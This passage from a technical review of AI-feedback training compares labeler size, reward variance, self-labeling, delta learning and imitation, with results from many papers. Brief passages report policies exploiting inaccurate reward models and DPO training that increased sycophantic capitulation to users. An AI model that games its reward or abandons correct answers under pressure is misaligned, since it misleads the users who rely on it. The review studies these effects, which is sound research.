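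Results also varied between evaluations. A policy trained with PaLM 2 Large and the same labeling prompt scored 71% against the SFT model in the main experiment and 67% in a separate experiment on prompts. The human-labeled summarization policy scored 61% after length correction in the main results and 67% in an experiment on combining human and AI labels. Both differences are larger than the one between the two labelers. Each condition also seems to have had only one training run, so the figures don't include variation between training runs.

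Comparing the two AI-labeled policies directly would have been more efficient. Under the Bradley-Terry model, win rates of 71% and 68% over a common opponent imply that the first policy would beat the second about 53.5% of the time. Detecting that difference from 50% takes about 1,600 comparisons in total. Lee and colleagues report direct comparisons for several other pairs of policies but not for this one.

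### From accurate labels to a good policy

The difference in labeler strength is much easier to see in the reward models than in the policies. On held-out human preferences for summaries, the reward model trained on human labels was right 79.3% of the time, the one trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels 74.2%, and the one trained on Extra-Small's labels 66.4%. The human-labeled reward model had an advantage on this test because its training labels came from the same pool of annotators as the test labels. The two AI-labeled reward models differed by nearly 8 points, while their policies differed by 3 points or less.

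The experiment on labeling prompts is harder to explain if accuracy is what matters. The detailed prompt with written reasoning led to a better policy than the short prompt, even though its reward model was less accurate.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Accuracy measures only whether a reward model puts answers in the right order. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the answers' scores are, because each update favors an answer in proportion to how far its score is above the policy's average. If all the likely answers score nearly the same, the policy hardly changes.

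Their measure of this separation is reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers that the current policy would write. It can also be expressed in terms of two answers, $y$ and $y'$, sampled independently from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Razin and colleagues prove that the time $t$ needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound that grows as the variance $V$ of the starting policy's rewards shrinks:

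$$t \;\geq\; C\,V^{-1/3}$$

The constant $C$ depends on the size of the desired improvement, the strength of the KL penalty and properties of the policy. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's scores.

Suppose a policy writes two summaries of a post equally often, one better than the other, and two reward models score them on a scale from −1 to 1. The first model gives the better summary 0.51 and the other 0.49, for a variance of 0.0001. The second gives them 0.8 and 0.2, for a variance of 0.09. Both rank the pair correctly, but the second model's scores have 900 times the variance. If the scores for every post were similar to these, the minimum training time would be almost ten times as long with the first model. The second could misrank a fair number of other pairs and still improve the policy faster.

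Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using an existing reward model's scores as the "true" reward. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but compressed the scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
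|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. The gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The researchers compared only a few reward models, one of them artificial, so the exact correlations shouldn't carry much weight. They also found that accuracy still helps in longer training, because a policy can eventually learn to exploit an inaccurate reward model.

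This could explain the result with the two prompts. Bai and colleagues found that labels given after written reasoning tend to be close to 0 or 1. A reward model trained on more confident labels should score better and worse answers further apart, which would give the policy a stronger training signal. Lee and colleagues don't report reward variance, though, so this is a guess.

The reward models scored 79.3%, 74.2% and 66.4% for accuracy on OpenAI's comparisons. Those comparisons often involved summaries from different policies, and none came from the Extra-Small policy in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The scores may therefore overstate or understate how well the reward models judged the summaries that this policy wrote during training.

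Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model can differ between policies. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, and none was best for every policy. One of the four had the highest variance for every policy, but it was so inaccurate that its large gains in reward did not produce the largest true improvements. A small effect of labeler strength on PaLM 2 Extra-Small is therefore limited evidence about other policies.

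### Letting the labeler score each answer

In direct RLAIF, the labeler grades every new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, so no reward model is needed. Lee and colleagues used Extra-Small as the labeler to reduce computation. On summaries, the resulting policy beat the SFT model 74% of the time, or 65% after length correction. It also beat the policy trained with a reward model fitted to Extra-Small's labels 60% of the time, or 56% after length correction.

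Using the same small labeler directly gave a raw gain of 6 points over the SFT model (74% against 68%), twice the gain from using a large labeler with a reward model. Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. Turning the labeler's preferences into a reward model may lose information, and a reward model trained on old answers becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Grading one answer at a time might also have helped by avoiding position bias, which was severe in Extra-Small. The labeling prompt also differed, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

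On helpful dialogue, the labeler and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, so labeler strength can't explain why the trained policy beat the SFT model 66% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this with 63% for the standard method, which used PaLM 2 Large as the labeler.

These results favor the method more clearly than the same-size control does. On summaries, a small labeler used directly did about as well as human labels (74% against 73%, or 65% against 61% after correction). However, the training procedure also differed in this comparison. An AI labeler can grade every new answer while a policy trains, which people can't do, and this advantage of AI feedback is unrelated to the labeler's accuracy.

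### When labeler size made a large difference

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, found a much larger effect of labeler size with the same kind of policy and the same summarization task. Their method, online DPO, also uses the labeler throughout training. At each step, the policy writes two answers to a prompt, the labeler picks one, and a DPO update makes that answer more likely. They trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small with three sizes of PaLM 2 as the labeler, and Google's Gemini Pro judged the results.

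| Labeler | Win rate over the SFT model | Win rate over the human-feedback (RLHF) policy |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 82% | 50% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 87% | 64% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 95% | 87% |

The policy trained with a same-size labeler was about as good as the one trained with RLHF, so nearly all of the lead over RLHF came from using larger labelers. Human evaluators' ratings showed a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, summaries averaged 3.38 with RLHF, 3.41 with the same-size labeler and 3.95 with the large one. Of the 0.57-point gain, 0.03 came from the method and 0.54 from labeler strength.

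The reward model may be why Lee and colleagues found so little difference between the two labelers. In their main experiments, PaLM 2 Large could influence the policy only through an Extra-Small reward model trained on a fixed set of pairs. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of using a reward model by running online DPO with the one from their own RLAIF policy in place of PaLM 2 Large. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained directly on PaLM 2 Large's labels. A reward model trained on a strong labeler's choices is evidently a poor substitute for the labeler, at least in this setting.

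Summary length may have exaggerated the effect of labeler size. Online DPO with the large labeler produced much longer summaries than the other methods. At any given length, people still scored them higher than summaries from RLHF and standard RLAIF, but Guo and colleagues don't compare the labeler sizes at matched lengths.

Direct scoring is possible with open models too. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compares AI scores with AI preferences on the same three tasks, using labelers from the Qwen2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families as well as GPT-4. That part of the study measures agreement with human preferences, so it can't show how much a labeler's size affects the trained policy.

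### The missing harmlessness control

The 12-point lead in harmlessness was the only clear advantage of AI labels over human ones in Lee and colleagues' main experiments, and it grew to 13 points after length correction. Because no same-size labeler was tested on harmlessness, we can't tell how much of the lead came from labeler strength. Strength would explain none of it if a policy trained with a same-size labeler also gave 88% harmless answers, and all of it if that figure were 76%. The summarization control can't settle this, because recognizing a harmful answer is a different skill from comparing two summaries.

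On held-out human preferences about harmlessness, the reward model trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the one trained on human labels. The less accurate reward model again produced the policy that evaluators rated better, but they judged only harm, so an evasive answer could count as a success.

An earlier experiment with open models suggests that labeler size can matter a great deal for harmlessness. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B with RLAIF, using preference data from either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B. Neither labeler had instruction tuning or worked examples. The preference model trained on LLaMA-7B's data agreed with human harmlessness labels 35.6% of the time, and the one trained on LLaMA-30B's data agreed 45.7% of the time, both worse than guessing.

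Yang and colleagues didn't compare the two RLAIF policies directly, but their results allow an estimate. At each size, GPT-4 compared a policy trained with their own method, RLCD, with both the RLAIF policy and the original LLaMA-7B. With the smaller model's data, the RLCD policy beat the original on harmlessness 82.8% of the time and the RLAIF policy 84.8% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, subtracting the log-odds gives the RLAIF policy's likely win rate over the original:

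$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{0.828}{0.172}-\log\frac{0.848}{0.152}\right)\approx 0.46$$

The same calculation for the other results gives these estimates.

| Model that supplied the preference data | Estimated harmlessness win rate over LLaMA-7B | Estimated helpfulness win rate over LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 46% | 63% |
| LLaMA-30B | 71% | 83% |

By this estimate, RLAIF with a same-size labeler didn't improve harmlessness, while RLAIF with the larger labeler improved it substantially. Human ratings fit the same pattern. But the larger model also wrote the answer pairs, so more than the labels changed.

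Another of their tests gives more reason to blame labeling. RLCD asks a model for one good and one bad answer and labels each pair by which answer was meant to be good, without judging the answers afterward. Yang and colleagues also had the model relabel the same pairs by comparing the answers. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels over the one trained on the new labels 86.0% of the time on harmlessness. With the 30-billion-parameter model, it did so only 54.6% of the time. The smaller model could write two usefully different answers but was bad at judging which was less harmful.

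PaLM 2 Extra-Small might have done better, because it was instruction-tuned and could have used the two worked examples in Lee and colleagues' harmlessness prompt. Training can make even a very small labeler useful. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, GPT-4 judged policies trained on labels from a 125-million-parameter model about as helpful and harmless as policies trained on human labels, though that labeler had learned from human preferences.

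## Labelers no stronger than the policy

Policies have improved with labels from a model a hundredth of their size, with labels from themselves, and without a labeler, under a rule that treated the answer from the larger of two models as the better one. AI feedback therefore can't work only by passing on a stronger model's ability. In most of these cases, though, some other information about which answer was better, such as human preferences, had entered the process earlier.

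### A labeler with 125 million parameters

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li split about 100,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons into two parts. They trained OPT-125M, a small model from Meta's OPT family, on the human labels in the first part, then hid the human labels in the second part and had the model supply new ones.

Tao and Li had trained OPT-125M with DPO, so they could use its probabilities as a reward instead of prompting it to choose the better answer. They labeled as better the answer whose probability had risen more, in relative terms, during that training.

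Next, they trained OPT policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on these labels, and matching policies on the original human labels for the same pairs. They measured quality by "gold reward", the average score from a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model that stands in for human raters. Policies trained on OPT-125M's labels scored about the same as those trained on human labels, or slightly higher. Two other tiny labelers gave similar results.

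| Source of labels | Gold reward, OPT-1.3B policy | Gold reward, Mistral-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

The small lead over human labels may be due to chance. Over five random splits of the data, the OPT-1.3B policy averaged 4.81 with OPT-125M's labels and 4.67 with human labels, but the variances between splits were 0.12 and 0.14. GPT-4 also compared AI-labeled and human-labeled versions of five policies on 100 prompts, and each version won about half the time. The margin of error with 100 prompts is about 10 percentage points, so this comparison could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

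Tao and Li then kept the OPT-1.3B policy and changed the labeler. Labels from OPT-1.3B, the same size as the policy, and from Llama 3 8B led to nearly the same gold reward as labels from OPT-125M. GPT-4, using a prompt based on Lee and colleagues' work, did no better than OPT-125M.

### Human preferences inside a small labeler

OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B had all been trained on human labels from the same dataset, while GPT-4 was only prompted. Labeler strength seems to matter little in these results, but comparing GPT-4 with OPT-125M changes both the labeler's size and its training. A fair test of size would have trained GPT-4 on the same human labels or used OPT-125M without them.

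Yang and colleagues' RLCD experiment is closer to the second of these tests because neither of its labelers had learned from human preferences. In that experiment, the larger labeler seemed to make the policy much more harmless. Size probably matters a great deal when a labeler relies on what it learned in pretraining, and much less after people have taught it the task.

Training a small labeler may not take many human labels. When Tao and Li gave OPT-125M human labels for a sixteenth of the dataset, about 6,250 comparisons, the policy trained on its labels still came close to the one trained on human labels. A developer could use a labeler like this to turn a small amount of human feedback into labels for many more pairs, though Tao and Li don't report how a policy trained on the 6,250 comparisons alone performs.

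OPT-125M's labels worked well even though they matched the annotators' choices on only 60.6% of pairs, slightly below PaLM 2 Extra-Small's rate on Reddit summaries. To see whether random errors would be equally harmless, Tao and Li flipped human labels at random until 39.4% were wrong. They trained OPT-1.3B policies on both sets of labels, and on the correct and incorrect parts of each set separately. Before any fine-tuning, the policy scored about 2.2.

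| Pairs used for training | OPT-125M's labels | Human labels with random flips |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only pairs that match the human labels | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only pairs that contradict the human labels | 4.01 | 1.53 |

Training only on OPT-125M labels that contradicted the human labels still improved the policy, while training on randomly reversed labels made it worse than the untrained model. The results differ because OPT-125M's labels mostly contradicted the human ones on close pairs. The answers it chose averaged 2.27 points more gold reward than the ones it rejected when its labels matched the human labels, and only 0.36 points less when they didn't. The gold reward model also scored OPT-125M's choice higher on 44.3% of the pairs where the labels differed, so some of the apparent errors may have been the annotators'.

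An agreement rate can make a weak labeler look worse than it is, because a mistake between two nearly equal answers counts as much as choosing a terrible one.

### Models that label their own answers

Another way to help a weak labeler is to ask it easier questions. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) prompted a model to score its own answers to supply its own training rewards. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried this kind of scoring with models that answer questions about images, using a long prompt that asked for one overall score per answer. It worked badly. People judged the higher-scoring answer to be at least as good as the other in only 66.7% of pairs.

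Their alternative breaks each answer into separate claims, so the labeler checks one claim at a time instead of judging the whole answer. If an answer states that a clock reads around 11:20, the labeler gets the image and the question "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The labeler rejects a claim if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", and the answer with fewer rejected claims wins.

Yu and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback for LLaVA 1.5 7B, a model that described objects that were not in the image in 54.5% of its answers on one test.

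| Source of feedback | Preferred answer at least as good, according to people | Answers with invented objects after training |
|---|---|---|
| 34B labeler, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| 12B labeler, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| 34B labeler, one overall score | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Existing dataset labeled by GPT-4V | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Replacing the 34-billion-parameter labeler with the 12-billion one made results 12.4 points worse, so labeler strength made a difference. But asking the larger labeler for one overall score made results 32.5 points worse and removed nearly all the benefit of training. The two labelers also come from different model families, so size may not explain the whole gap between them. The comparison with the GPT-4V dataset is even less controlled, because that dataset's answers came from other models.

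In a stricter test, Yu and colleagues trained OmniLMM 12B on labels from a version of itself without RLHF. The share of its answers that contained invented objects fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. On 146 questions where people checked the answers for any kind of invented content, the share fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, below GPT-4V's 45.9%. During labeling, a Llama 3 8B model trained on examples from the larger Llama 3 70B split the answers into claims and wrote the questions for the labeler. That was outside help, but Llama 3 8B reads only text, so it couldn't have supplied information about what was in the pictures.

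Together with Lee and colleagues' same-checkpoint run on helpful dialogue, this is good evidence that a model can improve from its own judgments. The method depends on answers made up of facts that the labeler can check one by one. It would be harder to apply to a tactful refusal, because much of its quality depends on its tone and what it leaves out.

### Preference pairs without a labeler

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed the labeler. They hypothesize that preference training can use the difference in quality between two answers, the delta, even when the policy can already write an answer as good as the better one. Supervised fine-tuning pulls a policy toward its training examples, so weak examples make it weaker. DPO pushes the policy away from the rejected answer and toward the chosen one, and can continue in that direction past the chosen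 answer.

They first tested this by counting bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 per answer. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO training that preferred answers with three headings to answers with two, it used 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. Training on pairs in which both answers had three headings barely changed the average, and reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1. The experiment also shows a danger of the method, since the pairs set no upper limit on the number of headings.

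For a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The developers of Tülu 3 had built its preference data by collecting answers from strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and paying about $10,000 for GPT-4o to grade them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but generated new answers with two small models from the same family, and always labeled the larger model's answer as better.

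| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Chosen model's own average on 11 benchmarks | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, graded by GPT-4o | Many models | 63.0 |

They also had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. Its labels agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time. The policy trained on them averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the policy trained on the size rule's labels, so using a very strong labeler did not raise the average on these pairs.

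This result depends on how the pairs were made. If a 3-billion-parameter model wrote one answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the other, you can tell which is probably better without reading them. In constitutional AI and in Lee and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the policy writes both answers, so the labeler has to read them to judge which is better. A stronger labeler can help much more in that case.

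The chosen model was also stronger than its average suggests. Qwen 2.5 3B outscored the policy on seven of the 11 benchmarks, including a math test where it scored 63.1 and the policy scored 31.2. The policy's rise to 42.6 on that test may be ordinary learning from a model that was better at math. The instruction-following test is better evidence for the hypothesis, because the policy rose from 71.3 to 78.6 even though Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 64.0.

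### Why the difference between two weak models can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple yes-or-no classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, and one direction, $\theta^*$, classifies everything correctly. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between a model's direction and $\theta^*$, the model's accuracy is $1-\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$. This cosine is $\alpha_0$ for the policy, $\alpha_c$ for the model that produced the chosen labels, and $\alpha_r$ for the weaker model that produced the rejected ones.

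Training moves the policy along the difference between the other two directions. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the policy becomes more accurate if

$$\underbrace{(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)}_{\text{useful signal}} \;>\; \underbrace{\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle}_{\text{shared errors}}$$

Each $e$ represents a model's errors, the part of its direction perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The angle brackets measure how much two models' errors point the same way.

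Suppose the policy is 80% accurate and its two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. The cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the useful signal is about 0.096. If the three models' errors are unrelated, the term for shared errors is random, with a typical size of about 0.013 in 2,000 dimensions. The policy will therefore almost certainly improve, even though it was already more accurate than both teachers.

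Language models learn from much the same text, so their errors are probably related. If the chosen model shares the policy's mistakes more than the rejected model does, the right-hand side grows and training can reinforce those mistakes.

The theory also predicts larger gains from larger differences in quality, and Geng and colleagues found this up to a point. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The policy's average score rose with the difference between the paired models' grades from GPT-4o, then leveled off once that difference reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Once the model that supplied the chosen responses was about as good as the policy, using a better one hardly improved the results.

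Two pairings made the policy worse than it had been before training. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers in these runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that lowering both is especially harmful when even the rejected answers are much better than the policy's own, because the policy learns to avoid good behavior.

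### Delta learning in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI adopted the method for its open Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a test with a 7-billion-parameter policy that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Fine-tuning the policy on answers from Qwen3-32B lowered its average to 64.5. Using DPO to train the original policy to prefer those same answers over answers from Qwen3-0.6B raised its average to 72.9. The contrast between the two models' answers improved the policy, even though imitating the better answers made it worse.

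However, Qwen3-32B averaged 83.2 and outscored the policy on all ten benchmarks. Olmo 3 shows that the method works in a full training pipeline, but it doesn't test weak supervision.

These benchmarks mostly measure reasoning, code and knowledge, and harmlessness may respond differently. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, whose preference training also used delta learning, the safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9 during that stage. The preference data included other material, so the size rule may not have caused the drop.

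A size rule can also teach unintended behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave up correct answers to factual questions when the user objected. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model did so 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after.

About half of the preference data for that stage paired a preferred answer from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on the GPT-4.1 pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

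Blank and colleagues found no examples of a model giving in to a user in the data, so a labeler reading the pairs one at a time would have had nothing suspicious to reject. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the policy trained with DPO seems to have picked up that difference from unrelated answers. When they reversed the labels, the policy's rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. Across 15 policies trained on different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the policies' rates.

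Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain how a fixed pair of models can also teach irrelevant habits. Let $p_c$ be how often the chosen model's answers have some stylistic feature, and $p_r$ how often the rejected model's answers have it. Someone who looked only at that feature could pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

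If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. The policy can then reduce its loss by using more bullet points instead of writing better answers. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same pattern. With a large pool of models, each one writes chosen answers for some prompts and rejected answers for others, so much of the pattern cancels out.

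In their experiments, the original preference data for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, built with many generators and a model as judge, raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Data from single pairs of models left the average roughly unchanged. This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' result on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, where a single pair did as well as the original data (55.0 against 54.8). The two groups used different policies and pairs, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

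Curci and colleagues also found that adding more generators, without adding a judge, recovered part of the loss for most policies. Datasets with a strong judge usually draw on many generators as well, so their advantage over single-pair data can reflect the variety of answers as well as the judge. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling both answers in a pair from the same model, so that their styles were similar. When they replaced the preferred answers with human-written ones, the rate of answers with invented objects rose from 10.1% to 25.7%.

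### When no stronger model exists

Unlike the developer of the world's most capable model, open developers can usually use a labeler stronger than the model they are training. They also disclose which models they used, such as GPT-4o for Tülu 3 and GPT-4.1 for Olmo 3 7B Instruct.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model on pairs of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B reasoning reused from Olmo 3. Such a model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. At first, DPO left the model less accurate than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. The developers then switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks, and DPO improved the model's answers without harming its reasoning. A bad result with weak or borrowed labels can therefore come mainly from the training settings.

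None of these recipes is a good guide to what a leading laboratory could do alone, but an experiment by Geng and colleagues comes closer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The training data contained no answer better than the policy could already write, and no model judged the answers. A leading laboratory could do the same, since it will always have weaker models to supply the rejected answers.

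The average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while fine-tuning on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is much smaller than the 6.2 points that Tülu-3-8B-SFT gained from the Qwen pairs, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already been through Meta's post-training, which left less room for improvement. Repeating the test on a model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning would better show how much a developer could gain from its own model's answers.

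## Labelers stronger than the author of the demonstrations

When GPT-4 labels preferences for a policy trained on GPT-3.5's demonstrations, the preference stage introduces both a new training method and a better model. Sharma and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-4 write the demonstrations as well. Most of the advantage of AI feedback then disappeared, because policies that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better. Later open models have still gained from preference training after strong demonstrations, so the finding is probably narrower than it first appears.

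### Two ways to use GPT-4

The experiment used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared online. GPT-3.5 wrote the original answers. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude answer the same prompts, which gave them one weaker teacher and two stronger ones. They trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

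In the AI-feedback pipeline, a base model first learned from the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each of the other 90%, GPT-4 or Claude compared two answers, and DPO trained the policy on these preferences. In the imitation pipeline, the base model learned from the teacher's answers to all the prompts and had no preference training. Limiting demonstrations to 10% of the prompts did little harm to the feedback pipeline, because Llama 7B improved quickly with the first demonstrations and hardly at all after that.

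One answer in each pair came from the teacher and the other from the fine-tuned policy. RLAIF more often compares two of the policy's own answers, but Sharma and colleagues included the teacher's answer because they found that this produced better policies, and they wanted to test AI feedback under favorable conditions.

They scored the policies on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares each policy's answers to 805 instructions with those from an older version of GPT-3. The labeler also served as the judge, which ought to favor policies trained on its preferences. Their reported standard errors are between 1.6 and 1.8 points, so a difference of less than about 5 points between two policies could easily be noise.

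### Changing the teacher

When GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, labels from GPT-4 or Claude often raised the win rate by more than 10 points, but Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's labels.

For every base model, imitating the labeler's own answers worked as well as this pipeline or better. When GPT-4 was both teacher and labeler, the preference stage added little or nothing compared with imitating GPT-4 on all the prompts. The pattern was the same with Claude, and Llama 7B did better when it imitated Claude on all the prompts than when Claude was both teacher and labeler.

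Sharma and colleagues also repeated the test on Mistral 7B with a reward model and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The gains below are relative to the policy trained on GPT-3.5's demonstrations.

| GPT-4's contribution to Mistral 7B | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|
| Preference labels, used with DPO | 14.4 points |
| Preference labels, used with a reward model and PPO | 3.4 points at most |
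| Demonstrations, with no preference training | about 20 points |

The PPO figure is probably too low. Sharma and colleagues had little computing power for these runs and updated only a small set of added parameters. Their reward model agreed with GPT-4 on 84.2% of held-out pairs, but one answer in each pair came from GPT-3.5. The reward model may have learned partly to recognize GPT-3.5's style, which would not help it compare two answers from the policy.

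The DPO comparison may also slightly favor supervised fine-tuning, because Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for it but only one setting for DPO.

They concluded that AI feedback works when the labeler is better than the teacher. But every labeler was GPT-4 or Claude, so their runs closed that gap only by improving the teacher. They could also have closed it with a weaker labeler, by using GPT-3.5 to label pairs for a policy that had imitated GPT-3.5. If Mistral had still gained most of the 14 points, the preference method would explain the gain, and if it had gained nothing, the labeler's strength would explain it.

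*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) comes close to that missing test. The researchers used language models to simulate unreliable demonstrations and unreliable comparisons. After fine-tuning on the demonstrations, DPO on the comparisons gave little or no improvement in four settings and sometimes made the policy worse. A strong KL penalty prevented useful changes, while a weak one let the policy exploit the labeler's mistakes. On grade-school math problems, DPO worked when the comparisons were reliable.

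This supports the idea that preference training after weak demonstrations needs a good labeler. A good labeler can be small, since Tao and Li's 125-million-parameter labeler worked well after learning from human preferences. In the label-refinement study, improving the demonstrations helped more than DPO in all four settings, which also fits Sharma and colleagues' emphasis on the teacher.

### The same labeler with different base models

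Llama 7B may have gained little because its answers made uninformative preference pairs, or because it was bad at learning from preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested both explanations by training Llama 7B on the pairs made for Mistral 7B, and Mistral 7B on the pairs made for Llama 7B. The table gives the resulting win rates.

| Whose answers were in the pairs | Win rate with Llama 7B as the policy | Win rate with Mistral 7B as the policy |
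|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B's | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B's | 47.6% | 71.1% |

Mistral's pairs improved each policy by 2.6 points, which is about one standard error of the difference. Replacing Llama with Mistral as the policy raised the win rate by 23.5 points with either set of pairs. The base model therefore had a far larger effect than the source of the answers GPT-4 compared. Sharma and colleagues suggest that DPO resembles a classification problem, and that some base models have internal representations better suited to telling good answers from bad ones.

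If these pairs followed the usual scheme, though, the swap changed only one answer in each, because GPT-3.5 wrote the other in both datasets. Some of the 23.5 points also reflect differences that existed before preference training. If Mistral's 14.4-point gain ended at 71.1%, it started near 57%, well above where Llama finished.

Even so, GPT-4's labels improved most of the base models by over 10 points, but improved Llama 7B by much less. An experiment on a single policy can therefore make the same labeler look very useful or nearly useless, depending on the policy.

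### Answers the student never writes

Sharma and colleagues use a small simulation to explain how imitation can beat feedback from a perfect labeler. In this bandit problem, a policy picks one of 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The teacher's choices center on about the 80th percentile of reward and the student's on about the 40th.

For imitation, a policy learns from 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For AI feedback, the student supplies 500,000 pairs of its own actions, and the true reward decides which action in each pair is better. A reward model $r_\phi$ learns from these labels. The best policy under the usual KL penalty is then the student's distribution $\pi_s$, reweighted by the learned reward:

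$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_s(a)\,e^{r_\phi(a)/\beta}, \qquad \beta = 0.1$$

This policy is better than the original student but still much worse than the one that imitated the teacher. This is because the reweighting formula multiplies the probability that an action already has, so an action with a probability of zero stays at zero however good it is. The labels here contain no systematic errors, so a stronger labeler couldn't have closed the gap.

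A simplified version shows how much the student can move. Suppose its choices follow a bell curve centered on action 40 with standard deviation $s$, and the reward rises by $k$ with each action. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential shifts its center without changing its width:

$$\text{new center} = 40 + \frac{k\,s^2}{\beta}$$

If the reward runs from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best, $k$ is 0.01. With $s = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the center moves from 40 to 50, far short of the teacher's 80. A student with a wider spread of answers improves more, and with $s = 15$ the center reaches 62.5.

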